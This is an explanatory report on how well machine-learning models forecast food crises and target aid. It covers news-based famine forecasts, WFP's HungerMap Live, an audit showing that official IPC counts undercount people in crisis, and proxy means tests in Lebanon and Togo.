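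Seven alarms in ten are wrong, even though both of the model's rates looked good, because quiet district-months outnumber crises by 19 to one. With the same two rates in a country where half of all district-months were crises, the model would raise 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. Plain accuracy is even more misleading. The model in the first example is right 89.5% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 95% of the time.

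The model produces only probabilities, so someone has to decide how high a probability must be to count as an alarm. The 30% precision above belongs to the middle row of this invented table:

| Alarm threshold | Crises caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Low | 46 | 190 | 19% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 15 more crises but adds 76 false alarms, about five for each extra crisis caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 16 false alarms for each extra crisis caught. An official who thinks missing a crisis is ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the middle threshold. One who thinks it is three times as bad should choose the high threshold, and one who thinks it is twenty times as bad should choose the low one. This ratio is a value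 judgement of the kind Rudner described, so setting the threshold is a policy choice.

Often the budget determines the threshold instead. A donor that can fund 44 responses can act on every alarm in the top row, but not on the extra alarms that a lower threshold would add.

### Older tests: Malawi, the news and the experts

Most tests published before 2025 covered no more than a few countries. The University of Illinois' *How machine learning can improve food insecurity predictions* describes one in which Zhou and co-authors (2022), working with FEWS NET, used two years of data from Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda to predict food insecurity in a third year.

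In southern Malawi, the charity Catholic Relief Services ran sentinel sites, where local enumerators collected data from households every month. *Food Security Analysis and Forecasting* (2022) reports that a random forest did better than other methods on these data, and that the forecasts were 83% accurate up to four months ahead. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of households that were going hungry. The best predictors were a household's location and its own rating of its welfare. A model that relies on location is probably identifying places where hunger is chronic, which is less helpful when a shock hits somewhere new.

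World Bank researchers have worked on a model that forecasts when an area will move into a critical state and another that estimates the risk of famine, according to *On the forecastability of food insecurity* (Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2023). A third model, developed with computer scientists at New York University, uses news articles. In *Predicting food crises using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) started with 13 phrases close in meaning to food insecurity. They ran a language parser over 11.2 million articles to find causes mentioned alongside those phrases, such as "floods" and "pests" in a sentence about famine. They dropped terms that did not help predict the official food insecurity phase, which left 167. For each district and month, they calculated the share of articles that mentioned both the place and each term, and fed these shares to a random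 forest.

Researchers tested the forecasts, made three months ahead, on 21 countries between July 2009 and July 2020. They counted an outbreak when a district rose to Phase 3 or worse and stayed there for at least two consecutive rating periods, which gave 1,852 outbreaks. They set the models' alarm threshold so that 80% of alarms would be correct.

| Forecast | Outbreaks caught | Recall | Precision |
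|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET's experts | not given | 51% | 71% |
| Prices, weather, conflict and fixed traits | 1,145 | 62% | 80% |
| News | 1,432 | 77% | 80% |
| News and the other data together | 1,677 | 91% | 80% |

At 80% precision, the combined model would also have raised about 420 false alarms. It caught 43 of the 48 outbreaks in which a district reached Phase 4 or 5. That is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to predict an outbreak, not whether it would become an emergency.

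The Jamaame district of Somalia shows how news helped the model. News of violence there began to rise five months before the district jumped from Phase 2 to Phase 4 in 2011, while the standard count of conflict deaths recorded none there until the summer of 2012. But the model did worse where reporters wrote less. When Balashankar and colleagues removed the ten largest news sources, its error rose by 39%, though it stayed below that of the model without news. A government could do more damage to the forecasts by expelling reporters from one district, because all the local stories would disappear at once.

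*Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, later described the work as a pilot in 37 countries with "46% higher accuracy compared to existing systems". That figure is almost certainly the gain in recall from the 2023 test, where adding news to the other data in 21 countries raised the number of outbreaks correctly predicted from 1,145 to 1,677. The remaining 16 countries lacked those other data, so the researchers could compare the news model there only with the experts. They plan to turn the pilot into a live service with weekly updates for 78 countries.

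Of these findings, the comparison with FEWS NET's experts most weakens the case for leaving forecasting to analysts. Adding the experts' forecasts to the models also did not significantly improve the models' predictions. Still, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts. Donors read their forecasts and sent aid, which may have prevented some of the outbreaks they predicted, whereas nobody acted on the forecasts of a model built years later. Both were also scored against FEWS NET's own later ratings rather than an independent measure of hunger, and a model trained on official ratings copies any bias they contain.

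### The newest and largest test

The November 2026 study by Machefer and colleagues is much broader, using monthly data for 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. It forecasts FEWS NET's ratings three, six and nine months ahead, as well as those of the IPC and its West African counterpart, which nobody had modelled on this scale before.

The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible alarm thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of cases that are crises. The best model, a pretrained neural network for tables called TabPFN, scored 0.87 on the IPC ratings and 0.84 on FEWS NET's, counting only districts whose status changed. It also had clearly lower error than persistence. The researchers acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from the format of the forecasts, because persistence can only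 give a yes or no, while a model can give a probability such as 0.6. A boosted-tree model did not clearly beat persistence on FEWS NET's ratings when the researchers counted every district.

The model scored higher in countries where crises were more common, for the reason given in the worked example. In Nigeria it scored only 0.43, despite more than 11,000 test cases. In Afghanistan it scored 0.96 on the IPC ratings and 0.40 on FEWS NET's. But 91% of the Afghan cases were crises in the IPC data and 29% in the FEWS NET data, so guessing would have scored about 0.91 and 0.29. The model therefore improved on guessing by about 0.05 on the IPC ratings and 0.11 on FEWS NET's.

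The researchers also tried to predict emergencies (Phase 4 or worse) and deteriorations into or within crisis, but the results were unsatisfactory for both. In half of the test periods, such events made up less than 5% of cases, so the models had few examples to learn from. The models did about as well nine months ahead as three. That is useful for planning, but it also suggests that they rely mostly on slow-changing features of a place and are better at predicting where hunger is likely than when it will occur.

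A model's most important inputs may not be the problems a donor should try to fix. Machefer and colleagues checked this by estimating how sudden shocks affected the same district. The general level of food prices was the strongest predictor, but they found that it had no detectable effect on the chance of crisis three months later. Surges in conflict raised that chance by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database used, although conflict events ranked near the bottom of the model's inputs. They describe these estimates as only moderately robust to causes they did not measure.

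Models do even worse on some narrower tasks. Busker (2024) found that a model for the Horn of Africa performed poorly in crop-farming areas. Child malnutrition has been especially hard to predict from satellite and other remote data. Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition*, found that monthly field measurements were highly valuable for forecasting it.

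### HungerMap Live

WFP runs the best-known working system, HungerMap Live, a public website that has tracked food security since January 2020. According to WFP, it first trained the models on 14 years of data from 63 countries, including rainfall, market prices, conflict and night-time light. The models mainly estimated current hunger where there were no recent surveys. In April 2026, a new version added AI-assisted forecasts for 16 countries with the worst hunger, with support from Google. WFP's announcement gave no accuracy figures for the forecasts.

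Foini and colleagues, one of whom worked at WFP, tested a similar model that used XGBoost to forecast the share of people with insufficient food consumption up to 30 days ahead in six countries. At 30 days in Yemen, the model explained 72% of the variation, while repeating the last measurement explained 65%. In Syria, the figures were 47% and 31%. In Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali and Nigeria, where WFP had less than half as much training data as in Yemen, the model did worse than repeating the last measurement at every horizon.

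A model can also appear more certain than it should. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (Kopp, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) notes that WFP uses XGBoost for HungerMap, and tests a separate XGBoost model on regions of Nigeria and Chad whose hunger data were withheld from the model. Its 95% intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so 25% of the time in Nigeria and 19% in Chad. XGBoost does not produce such intervals by itself, so the shortfall is partly due to the method added to produce them, and WFP may use a different one.

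Kopp and colleagues also tested a statistical model that treats nearby places and dates as related. Its average errors were slightly smaller than XGBoost's, and its intervals contained the true value 99% and 97% of the time. But the intervals were about 34 percentage points wide in Nigeria. The forecast for a typical state might therefore be that between 30% and 64% of households are eating too little. An agency choosing between two states would often find their ranges overlap.

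Google researchers have automated more of the work. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models find data, combine them and choose a statistical model in response to a request in plain language. The researchers gave it WFP surveys for 30 Nigerian states and asked for estimates for local government areas. It explained 66% of the variation in the state surveys, against 32% for a baseline that used only the season and the year. Adding only satellite measures of vegetation to the baseline raised the figure to 60%. For the local areas, the average error fell from 13.6 to 10.0 percentage points, though the values used to measure that error were also statistical estimates. The system estimates current conditions where data are missing and does not forecast, and it still needed WFP's household surveys as training data.

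### Burhakaba, 2026

In 2026, WFP staff used HungerMap's AI tools to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a Somali district northwest of Mogadishu, according to the UN News article *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (Steinberg, 2026). WFP then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. "We knew it prior," said Simon Renk, who heads WFP's hunger analysis in Somalia. WFP could reach only about one in ten Somalis in need, and Renk added that better priorities do not make this shortage acceptable.

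It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed, because analysts had other reasons to look at Burhakaba. FEWS NET's *Agropastoral areas in and around Bay face a risk of Famine* (2026) shows that the network had been watching for a second failed harvest in the region since December. In mid-April a field survey found that 37.1% of young children in the district were acutely malnourished, above the 30% famine threshold, and treatment sites had fallen from 16 in 2024 to three. Steinberg does not say when HungerMap first flagged the district, or whether WFP would have chosen it anyway.

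*A new risk of famine arises* (2026), from Somalia's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), reports that acute malnutrition in Burhakaba district had fallen to 22.6% by August. It attributes the improvement largely to more health and nutrition aid, along with better food security. The rains, though below average, also helped, and there was no comparison group. The figures therefore suggest that aid worked in Burhakaba, but they cannot show that the algorithm caused the aid to go there or to arrive sooner.

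Burhakaba also illustrates a problem with scoring any warning that people act on. In May, analysts warned that the district faced a risk of famine through June. FSNAU's *2026 Jilaal Impact IPC Analyses Key Findings and Recommendations* (2026) shows that the warning applied only if the rains failed, prices kept rising sharply and aid did not increase. The rains held up well enough and aid did increase, so the conditions were never all met. A researcher who looked only at the outcome would still count the warning as a false alarm.

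With more cases, the distortion can become large. Suppose a model warns of ten famines, five of which would happen without aid, and aid prevents three of those five. Two famines occur, so the model's measured precision is 20%, when it would have been 50% without the aid. A donor may conclude that the model overpredicts famine. Worse, a new model trained on this record will learn that such conditions seldom end in famine, which is true only while the aid continues. FEWS NET believes that large-scale food aid probably prevented famine in southern Somalia in 2016/17 and again in 2022/23. In the last three months of 2026, food aid was due to reach less than 0.5% of the population. Models trained on the better-funded years could badly underestimate the risk of famine.

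A warning can also fail to come true for reasons other than aid. In September, FSNAU reported a risk of famine among displaced people in the town of Baidoa if El Niño brought severe floods. In November, IPC's *Somalia* (2026) withdrew the warning because the floods had not come. This outcome is evidence about the flood forecast, but it provides almost no evidence about whether floods would have led to famine. To score such warnings fairly, researchers would need a record of each warning's conditions and of the aid that arrived afterwards.

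### Which limits a stronger model would remove

In a *Nature Food* comment, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (August 2026), Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues warned that aid cuts were pushing early warning systems to adopt AI to save money. They recommend AI for tasks with plenty of data, such as climate forecasts and satellite images. Where data are patchy, they would use it to gather and organise information, and leave the forecast to an analyst who can be held accountable for it. They also want independent auditors to accredit the models, according to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*.

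The comment is an argument supported by examples, and two of its authors, Dave English and Tim Hoffine, work for FEWS NET, which employs such analysts. But Machefer is also an author, and she has no obvious reason to disparage the kind of model she builds.

Their best example comes from East Africa in 2022. The University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises, experts advise caution* reports that some households had reached the most severe level of hunger, but the representative survey data did not show it. Analysts knew the hunger scale's weaknesses, so they looked at reports of household debt, livestock sales and livestock condition. Anderson says the crisis would otherwise have come to light much later. The models tested so far would probably have missed it because they use fixed columns of numbers. A language model that could read the field reports might have caught it, if people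 were still there to write them.

Some of these limits come from the models and can be reduced. Newer methods can handle missing values, which older ones could not. When Machefer and colleagues withheld a district's previous rating, the scores of the two models that best tolerated missing data dropped by at most seven percentage points. Such models could help where a government delays or blocks an assessment, although the researchers could only test them in places that eventually received a rating. Kopp and colleagues showed that overconfident intervals can also be fixed, though the corrected intervals are wider because they reflect how little is known.

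Forecasting models probably also struggle with new kinds of shock. English asks how a model would account for the war in Ukraine, which cut off major exporters of wheat and fertiliser, if nothing like it had happened in the training data. A random forest has no good way to do this. A current general-purpose language model can infer that a country which imports its wheat from Ukraine is in trouble, but it is unknown whether it can turn that into a reliable forecast for a district. Neither Machefer and colleagues nor Balashankar and colleagues tested a language model.

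Other limits come from the data. In the clearest case, which Ferris describes in *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*, herds at first seemed to have died because FEWS NET's satellite images were taken at noon, when the cattle were hidden under trees. A better model might account for cattle seeking shade and flag the result as unreliable, but it could not count animals missing from the images. Photographs taken at another hour, or a call to a herder, would help more.

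Agencies are also collecting less field data just as they hope that AI will make up for the loss. WFP carried out 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before, and the Food and Agriculture Organization's emergency surveys fell by 31%, according to *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026). Foini and colleagues found that their model improved greatly with more observations, so cutting surveys to pay for models would also weaken the models.

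Manipulated data are harder to deal with. English told Ferris that governments may inflate crop yields, and that official inflation can differ wildly from what people experience. A stronger model could detect some of this by comparing reported harvests with satellite images of the fields, but it could not check a death count from a town that outsiders cannot enter. It would also have few famines to train on, since they are fortunately rare, and it could not determine whether a commander will open a road next month if he has not yet decided.

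Forecasts published in advance would settle more of these disputes than further tests on past crises. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an open system that issues 90-day forecasts for 43 countries and archives each one so that anyone can check it later. Pedersen set the system's starting weights by hand, and says he designed it to give accurate probabilities but has not yet shown that it does.

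## What a statistical audit found about official hunger counts

Researchers trained and tested most of these forecasting models on official hunger ratings, so a high score means little unless the ratings are roughly right. In 2022 the IPC commissioned an outside study of the accuracy of its ratings, according to EDGE Lab (2024), the research group of one of the academics involved. The study team then published a larger analysis in *Nature Food*. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the official counts miss about one in five people in crisis.

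The audit's full sample has 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, each covering one area at one time. About 917 million people lived in these areas. West African countries are absent because they use the Cadre Harmonisé.

### The suspicion of inflated figures

The researchers also interviewed 21 people who knew the IPC well, including its own staff, working group members and donor officials. Many believed its population figures were too high, and nobody complained that the IPC was too cautious about crises or emergencies. One donor said that working group members have an incentive to inflate the number of people "in crisis", because a higher number attracts money to the country. A former member thought the groups generally agreed on an area's phase but probably overestimated how many people were affected. There was also concern that vested interests could push up the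 figures for certain districts as political patronage.

Twenty-one interviews can't show how common this belief is, but others have reported it too. Lentz and colleagues quote two experts on humanitarian finance who wrote in 2016 of "deep suspicion among donors" that aid organisations had inflated figures for years to offset funding gaps. In Yemen, UN leaders warned repeatedly from 2017 that the country was on the brink of the largest famine in decades. The Sana'a Center's *A Data Case Study*, a critical account from a Yemeni research institute, notes that the warnings brought in hundreds of millions of dollars.

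### Too many areas just below the line

If working groups exaggerate hunger to attract money, they should do it at the 20% line between Phase 2 and Phase 3, where exaggerating brings in the most money. Most groups round the share of people in Phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%, so the last step below the line is 15%. With thousands of areas, the number at each step should rise and fall smoothly, because nothing about hunger makes 15% much more common than 20%. A bunching test checks for unexpectedly many areas on one side of the line and unexpectedly few on the other. Economists use the same test to detect taxpayers who keep their income just under the point where a higher rate begins.

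This invented table shows what the test looks for:

| People in Phase 3 or worse | Area's phase | Areas expected | Areas recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 15% | 2 | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| 20% | 3 or worse | 105 | 95 | −10 |
| 25% | 3 or worse | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| 30% | 3 or worse | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| 35% | 3 or worse | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The 40 extra areas at 15% match the 40 missing from the next three rows, so the groups probably lowered the figures for about 40 areas. If they had exaggerated instead, the surplus would be at 20% and the gap at 15%. The table can't show which 40 of the 140 areas should have higher percentages.

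Lentz and colleagues estimated the expected numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the real ones. They left out the steps from 15% to 30% one at a time, so that the bump would distort the curve less, and averaged the results. They found 46% more areas at 15% than the curve predicted, 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. There were also 3% fewer at 20%, but that difference could be chance. Curves of other shapes gave much the same result. In assessments with unrounded figures, areas clustered at 17% to 19%.

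Of every 146 areas recorded at 15%, 100 fit the curve and 46, a little under a third, do not. Some of those 46 may have moved up from 10%, where there also seem to be too few areas, and that would overstate hunger slightly without changing the phase. The excess therefore does not mean that 46% of Phase 2 areas belong in Phase 3.

### Comparing the counts with the surveys

For 1,849 of the assessments, from 15 countries between 2020 and 2022, the researchers also had the survey results that the working groups had used. These contain up to five indicators, each with its own cut-off for Phase 3. Two measure what people eat, one asks about going hungry, and two record how families cope, for example by skipping meals or selling animals. Two national rounds from the study's appendix show how far the indicators can disagree, with each figure averaged over the country's areas:

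| Share in Phase 3 or worse | Afghanistan, March 2021 | Yemen, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | 77% | 46% |
| Livelihood coping strategies | 52% | 61% |
| Dietary diversity score | 33% | 24% |
| Household hunger scale | 31% | 34% |
| Reduced coping strategies index | 15% | 38% |
| Plain average of the five | 42% | 41% |
| Working group's figure | 34% | 50% |

The main estimate comes from comparing the last two rows across all 1,849 assessments. The plain average puts 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the working groups counted 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is 23% of the higher figure, hence "one in five". Lentz and colleagues also used the worst indicator in each area, on the view that anyone short of food by any measure has a right to help. This gave 488.2 million, more than double the official count, though they acknowledge it probably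 overstates hunger.

These totals count people again each time a working group assessed their area, and Afghanistan appears four times. The proportion is therefore more informative than the 66.2 million, which is not the number of people missing from any one year's world total.

In 25 of the 27 national rounds, more areas fell below the average than above it. The exceptions were Djibouti and Yemen. Yemen is one of the countries where critics have complained most about exaggeration, and their suspicion may have some basis. But a single round is weak evidence, and the working group may have had good reasons for its higher figure.

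### Caution or local knowledge

There is no true count to check either figure against, because hunger of this kind can't be measured directly like a child's weight. EDGE Lab acknowledges that this leaves no true measure of the IPC's accuracy. "Undercount" here means a figure below the average of the indicators, and the IPC trains its analysts not to simply average them. A group of analysts may know, for example, that families who have already sold everything look better off on a coping index than they are, or that eating wild foods is normal in one district and a sign of distress in another. *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, the report that the IPC commissioned, calls the gap, more neutrally, "the impact of consensus".

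Lentz and colleagues tested several explanations. To see whether one misleading indicator had raised the average, they dropped each in turn, and the result held, except possibly among countries with only three indicators. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test whether working groups lowered their figures because food aid was on its way, and the link there was weak at best. The gap was larger where the indicators disagreed more. Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks that working groups fear being accused of exaggeration, and "when in doubt, they undercount" (UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*).

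Local knowledge would also matter most where indicators conflict, but it should move some figures up and others down. Instead, as the indicators disagreed more, the low figures fell further below the average and the high ones moved closer to it. Local knowledge explains the bunching even less well, because it gives a group no reason to stop just short of 20%. Caution therefore seems the best explanation for at least part of the pattern, although no researcher has observed the closed meetings where it would happen.

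But by the researchers' rough calculation, the bunching accounts for only about 6.5% of the 66.2 million. The rest depends on whether a plain average is a fair standard, which is much more open to dispute. The researchers also found no clear undercount of people in Phase 4 or worse, so the doubt mostly concerns people in crisis rather than in an emergency.

The audit covers only the step at which a working group turns survey results into a count, so donors could still be right that figures are inflated at other steps. Families may exaggerate their hunger to an enumerator, a census may overstate a district's population, or an agency may pad its appeal afterwards. But a donor who responds by discounting every figure could make an undercount worse. If 100,000 people are in crisis and a cautious working group counts 77,000, a donor who takes off a fifth for suspected exaggeration will plan for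 about 62,000.

An even undercount would do less harm to triage than an uneven one, because if every district's figure were a fifth too low, the neediest would still come first. *Inside the black box*, a companion study of the same 1,849 assessments, gives reason to doubt that the error is even. Working groups followed the IPC's guidance, but it allows a wide range of results from the same data. Groups in different countries weighted the indicators differently, and there was some evidence that the weights changed over time in the same place. Two districts with the same official share of hungry people may therefore not be equally hungry.

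Lentz and colleagues would keep the consensus process but have groups explain any figure that differs greatly from the indicators. This would take little effort and help outsiders judge whether a group was drawing on local knowledge or being cautious. Anyone can repeat the bunching test on public data, but not the comparison behind the main estimate, because the countries own the survey results and did not let the researchers publish them.

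### One famine threshold for every country

Critics also say that the IPC recognises famine too late in some places. *Rethinking current famine classification*, by de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, argues that the IPC's threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day was designed for rural Africa and suits middle-income cities badly. Before October 2023 fewer than 0.1 people in 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so deaths from causes other than injury would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan a sixfold or sevenfold rise would be enough.

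Deaths also rise late in a famine. In the western Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day three months before mortality rose. Deaths among children aged one to four eventually increased sevenfold in the major cities, but only to 0.5 per 10,000 a day, far below the IPC's threshold of 4 for children under five. De Zwarte and colleagues add that a test based on deaths encourages authorities to restrict access to the data. They want agencies to collect data on earlier signs, such as birth weight, which fell by 300 grams among Dutch babies whose mothers went hungry in the last third of pregnancy.

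The argument for one fixed standard is that it makes assessments comparable. According to *Inside the black box*, before the IPC began in 2004, agencies published conflicting assessments of the same country, and the confusion slowed the response. Separate thresholds would bring back some of that confusion, since each government could argue about its own normal death rate.

Under a fixed rate, a death also counts the same in every country. A sixfold or sevenfold rise to 2 deaths per 10,000 a day implies a normal rate of about 0.3 in rural Somalia. Reaching the threshold takes 1.7 extra deaths per 10,000 a day there and 1.9 in Gaza, so the two requirements differ much less than the ratios do. If famine instead meant a sevenfold rise everywhere, a city like Gaza would qualify at 0.7 deaths per 10,000 a day, but a Somali district where deaths had risen fivefold, to 1.5, would not, even though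 its death rate was twice as high.

The objection about lateness is stronger, but it supports acting on earlier signs rather than setting a different death rate for each country. Birth weights are most useful where clinics deliver and weigh most babies, probably including the middle-income cities that worry de Zwarte and colleagues. Agencies could use birth weights to warn of famine sooner and still use the death rate to compare famines.

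### What models learn from these labels

A model trained on official ratings will reproduce any tendency in them to undercount crises. Suppose that 40 of 100 districts are truly in crisis, but the official ratings include only 32 of them. If a model flags all 40 and no others, its measured precision is only 80%, because the official ratings don't count eight of those districts as in crisis, while a model that matches the working groups' ratings scores 100%. A researcher who picks the model with the higher score will therefore choose the one that misses eight districts, and further tests against official ratings will keep supporting that choice.

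The IPC's own projections have the same problem. EDGE Lab reports that they were neither systematically higher nor lower than the later official counts. But working groups produce both figures, so the two would also agree if both were too low.

Developers can avoid the working groups' caution by training on survey results, as Foini and colleagues did with food consumption. They then have to choose an indicator. Depending on that choice, a model for Afghanistan in March 2021 could have learned that 77% of people were in crisis or that 15% were. Comparing each model's predictions with later child malnutrition would help developers choose, and the researchers who did the audit are now studying which indicators predict it. A model trained on IPC classifications would also learn to classify famine only after people had died, even if its data included earlier signs.

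### Fewer surveys behind the figures

The supply of data is also shrinking, though the headline figures need careful interpretation. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) reports that the share of essential crisis data that was available and up to date fell from 74% to 68% across 22 humanitarian operations. Up-to-date data on food security ratings rose by 14%, but only because West African countries published theirs on time after delays the year before. Food security, nutrition and poverty had the lowest share of the six data categories, at 46%, partly because only 14% of the operations had a current poverty rate. Up-to-date data on food prices and on acute malnutrition each fell by 5%.

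These percentages measure whether a current dataset exists, not how many families enumerators interviewed for it. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* reports that WFP has cut its household survey rounds from two a year to one, reduced its samples and stopped monitoring some areas it considers less vulnerable. In Sudan, which had a famine in 2025, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for that year took place. Jean-Martin Bauer, who co-wrote the article, runs food security analysis at WFP and so has an interest in its funding, but the cuts he describes are specific.

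Some countries have dropped out of the count. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* notes that 18 of the 65 countries and territories chosen for the latest global report on food crises had no usable data on acute hunger. By its estimate, about 44 million people in crisis, or 13% of the total, lived in countries without such data in 2025. They are missing in addition to anyone working groups undercount elsewhere. Such gaps were the main reason one global estimate fell from 343 million people in 2024 to 318 million in 2025, according to ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025*.

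Smaller survey samples could also worsen the undercount in countries that still have ratings. They make each indicator less reliable, so the indicators will probably disagree more often, and working groups' figures fell furthest below the average when indicators disagreed. All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, according to the Center for Global Development. That is 0.5% of the roughly $6 billion in yearly aid that IPC ratings help to direct.

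## Tests and trials of formulas that choose households

An agency that knows how many people in a district are hungry must still choose which families to help. Many agencies do this with a proxy means test, a formula that scores households. Most of these tests are ordinary regression formulas, though some newer ones apply machine learning to mobile phone records. Researchers have studied whether such formulas find the poor, whether aid targeted this way does more good than aid targeted in other ways, and whether people accept the result. Formulas often do better on some of these measures than on others, even within a single trial.

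### The formula and its errors

In Lebanon, UNHCR and WFP have used a regression formula since 2016 to decide which Syrian refugee families receive cash. Altındağ, O’Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, describe a version with this form:

log(spending per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a recorded trait, and each b is its weight. The result, converted back into dollars, is the family's predicted monthly spending per person. In the study, a family counted as severely vulnerable if that figure was below $87, roughly the amount per person that the Lebanese government thought a family needed to subsist.

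In an invented example, a formula starts at 5.2, subtracts 0.12 for each family member, and adds 0.25 if an adult finished secondary school. A family of six with no such adult scores 4.48, which converts to an estimate of $88 per person, just above the cut-off for aid. A seventh member would lower the estimate to $78 and the family would qualify, so a family could miss out on aid because its baby had not been registered.

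Ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit the surveyed sample, but with many traits it also fits the sample's peculiarities, which makes its predictions worse for everyone else. Altındağ and colleagues used the lasso, which caps the total size of the weights, so traits that add little to the prediction get a weight of zero. They set the cap by repeatedly fitting the formula on nine-tenths of the sample and testing it on the remaining tenth.

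No such formula predicts spending exactly. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 households are poor and an agency has 400 places. The formula gives 280 of them to poor households:

| | Gets aid | Gets no aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Not poor | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The 120 poor households left out are 30% of the poor (exclusion error), and the 120 better-off households chosen fill 30% of the places (inclusion error). The two rates are equal because there are as many places as poor households, so each place that goes to a better-off household leaves one poor household without aid. With more or fewer places, the rates differ. Many accuracy tests set the number of places equal to the number of poor households, which is why they produce a single error rate.

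Whether an error rate of 30% is good depends on how hard it was to pick out the poor households. A lottery would give 160 of the 400 places to poor households, so both its error rates would be 60%, and the formula halves them. If only 100 of the 1,000 households were poor and there were 100 places, a lottery's error rates would be 90%, and a formula with error rates of 45% would also halve them. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, note that comparisons between programmes often overlook this difference in difficulty.

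### Finding the poor from refugee records

Most proxy means tests require a short visit to every household that might qualify. The Lebanon formula avoids the visits by using what UNHCR already records when refugees register, such as age, education, former occupation, disability and district. It does not include what a family owns. The agencies used it to direct over $380 million a year in cash and other aid.

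Altındağ and colleagues trained the formula on 4,364 surveyed households. Its inclusion error was 30.9% and its exclusion error was 26.7%. A formula that also used survey answers about housing and possessions had errors of 28.6% and 24.3%, but the difference could be due to chance. A random forest had a lower exclusion error, 23.1%, but a higher inclusion error, 39.1%.

Three of the study's authors worked for UNHCR, which runs part of the programme, so an independent check was valuable. In July 2018, after the researchers had finished the model, enumerators who did not know its predictions measured spending in 521 other households. The model's errors were 29% to 30%, slightly lower than the researchers had estimated for the same districts.

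Visiting all 200,000 or so households would have cost about $5 million. The researchers estimated that the same money could support 2,300 more families, roughly the number that the more accurate survey formula would have kept from being wrongly excluded. Adding a question about the type of housing to the registration form would gain almost as much accuracy for very little money.

The agencies also had to decide how the formula should treat current aid, which no statistical method could settle. A family that receives cash spends more, so a formula that counted current aid as a trait could rate the family as wealthier because of last year's help, and the family could then lose that help. For the live programme, the team set the weights on current aid to zero by hand.

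### Finding the poor from phone records

Togo had no registry of household poverty when the pandemic began in 2020. Its government launched Novissi, a cash programme that people joined by dialling a code on a mobile phone. It started with informal workers around the capital, whom the government identified by the occupations listed on the voter roll. By late 2021 it had paid $34 million to 920,000 people, a quarter of the country's adults, according to *How machine learning and new data sources can better target aid* (Cheney, 2021).

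For a rural phase, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, designed the method and then evaluated it. They picked the cantons with the help of satellite images. To rank people within them, they surveyed phone subscribers, matched the answers to call records, and trained a model to recognise poverty from phone use. They then compared its exclusion errors with those of other methods, assuming in each case enough money for the poorest 29%:

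| Method | Rural programme, 2020 | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Paying everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Paying the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test with a full registry | not tested | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the area methods that the government considered. The larger reduction was from 67% to 53%, in the rural programme, and the smaller was from 52% to 50%, nationwide. The phone model's errors were 9% higher than those of an index of household possessions and 35% higher than those of a proxy means test, but both of those methods need a full social registry, which Togo could not have built in time in 2020. Nationwide, the simple rule of paying farm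 workers slightly outperformed the phone model.

The rural figures are less certain than the national ones. The 2020 phone survey could not measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test as their standard for who was poor. That test captured about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 53% therefore measures how often one formula disagreed with another, and both could have missed the same families.

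People also had to register before the model could select them. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model then identified 47% of the poor. If these steps were independent, about 14 of every 100 poor people would have got through all three, and a perfect model would have raised that only to 29. The true figures may differ because the steps overlap, but better outreach could have mattered as much as a better algorithm.

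Aiken and colleagues checked whether the model wrongly excluded some groups more than others, and found no large differences by sex, ethnicity, religion or age. But the check covered households whose phone numbers matched the operators' records, so it could not detect gaps in phone ownership. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone, compared with 33% of women. The programme let people register a SIM card on someone else's phone, which would have helped some women without phones.

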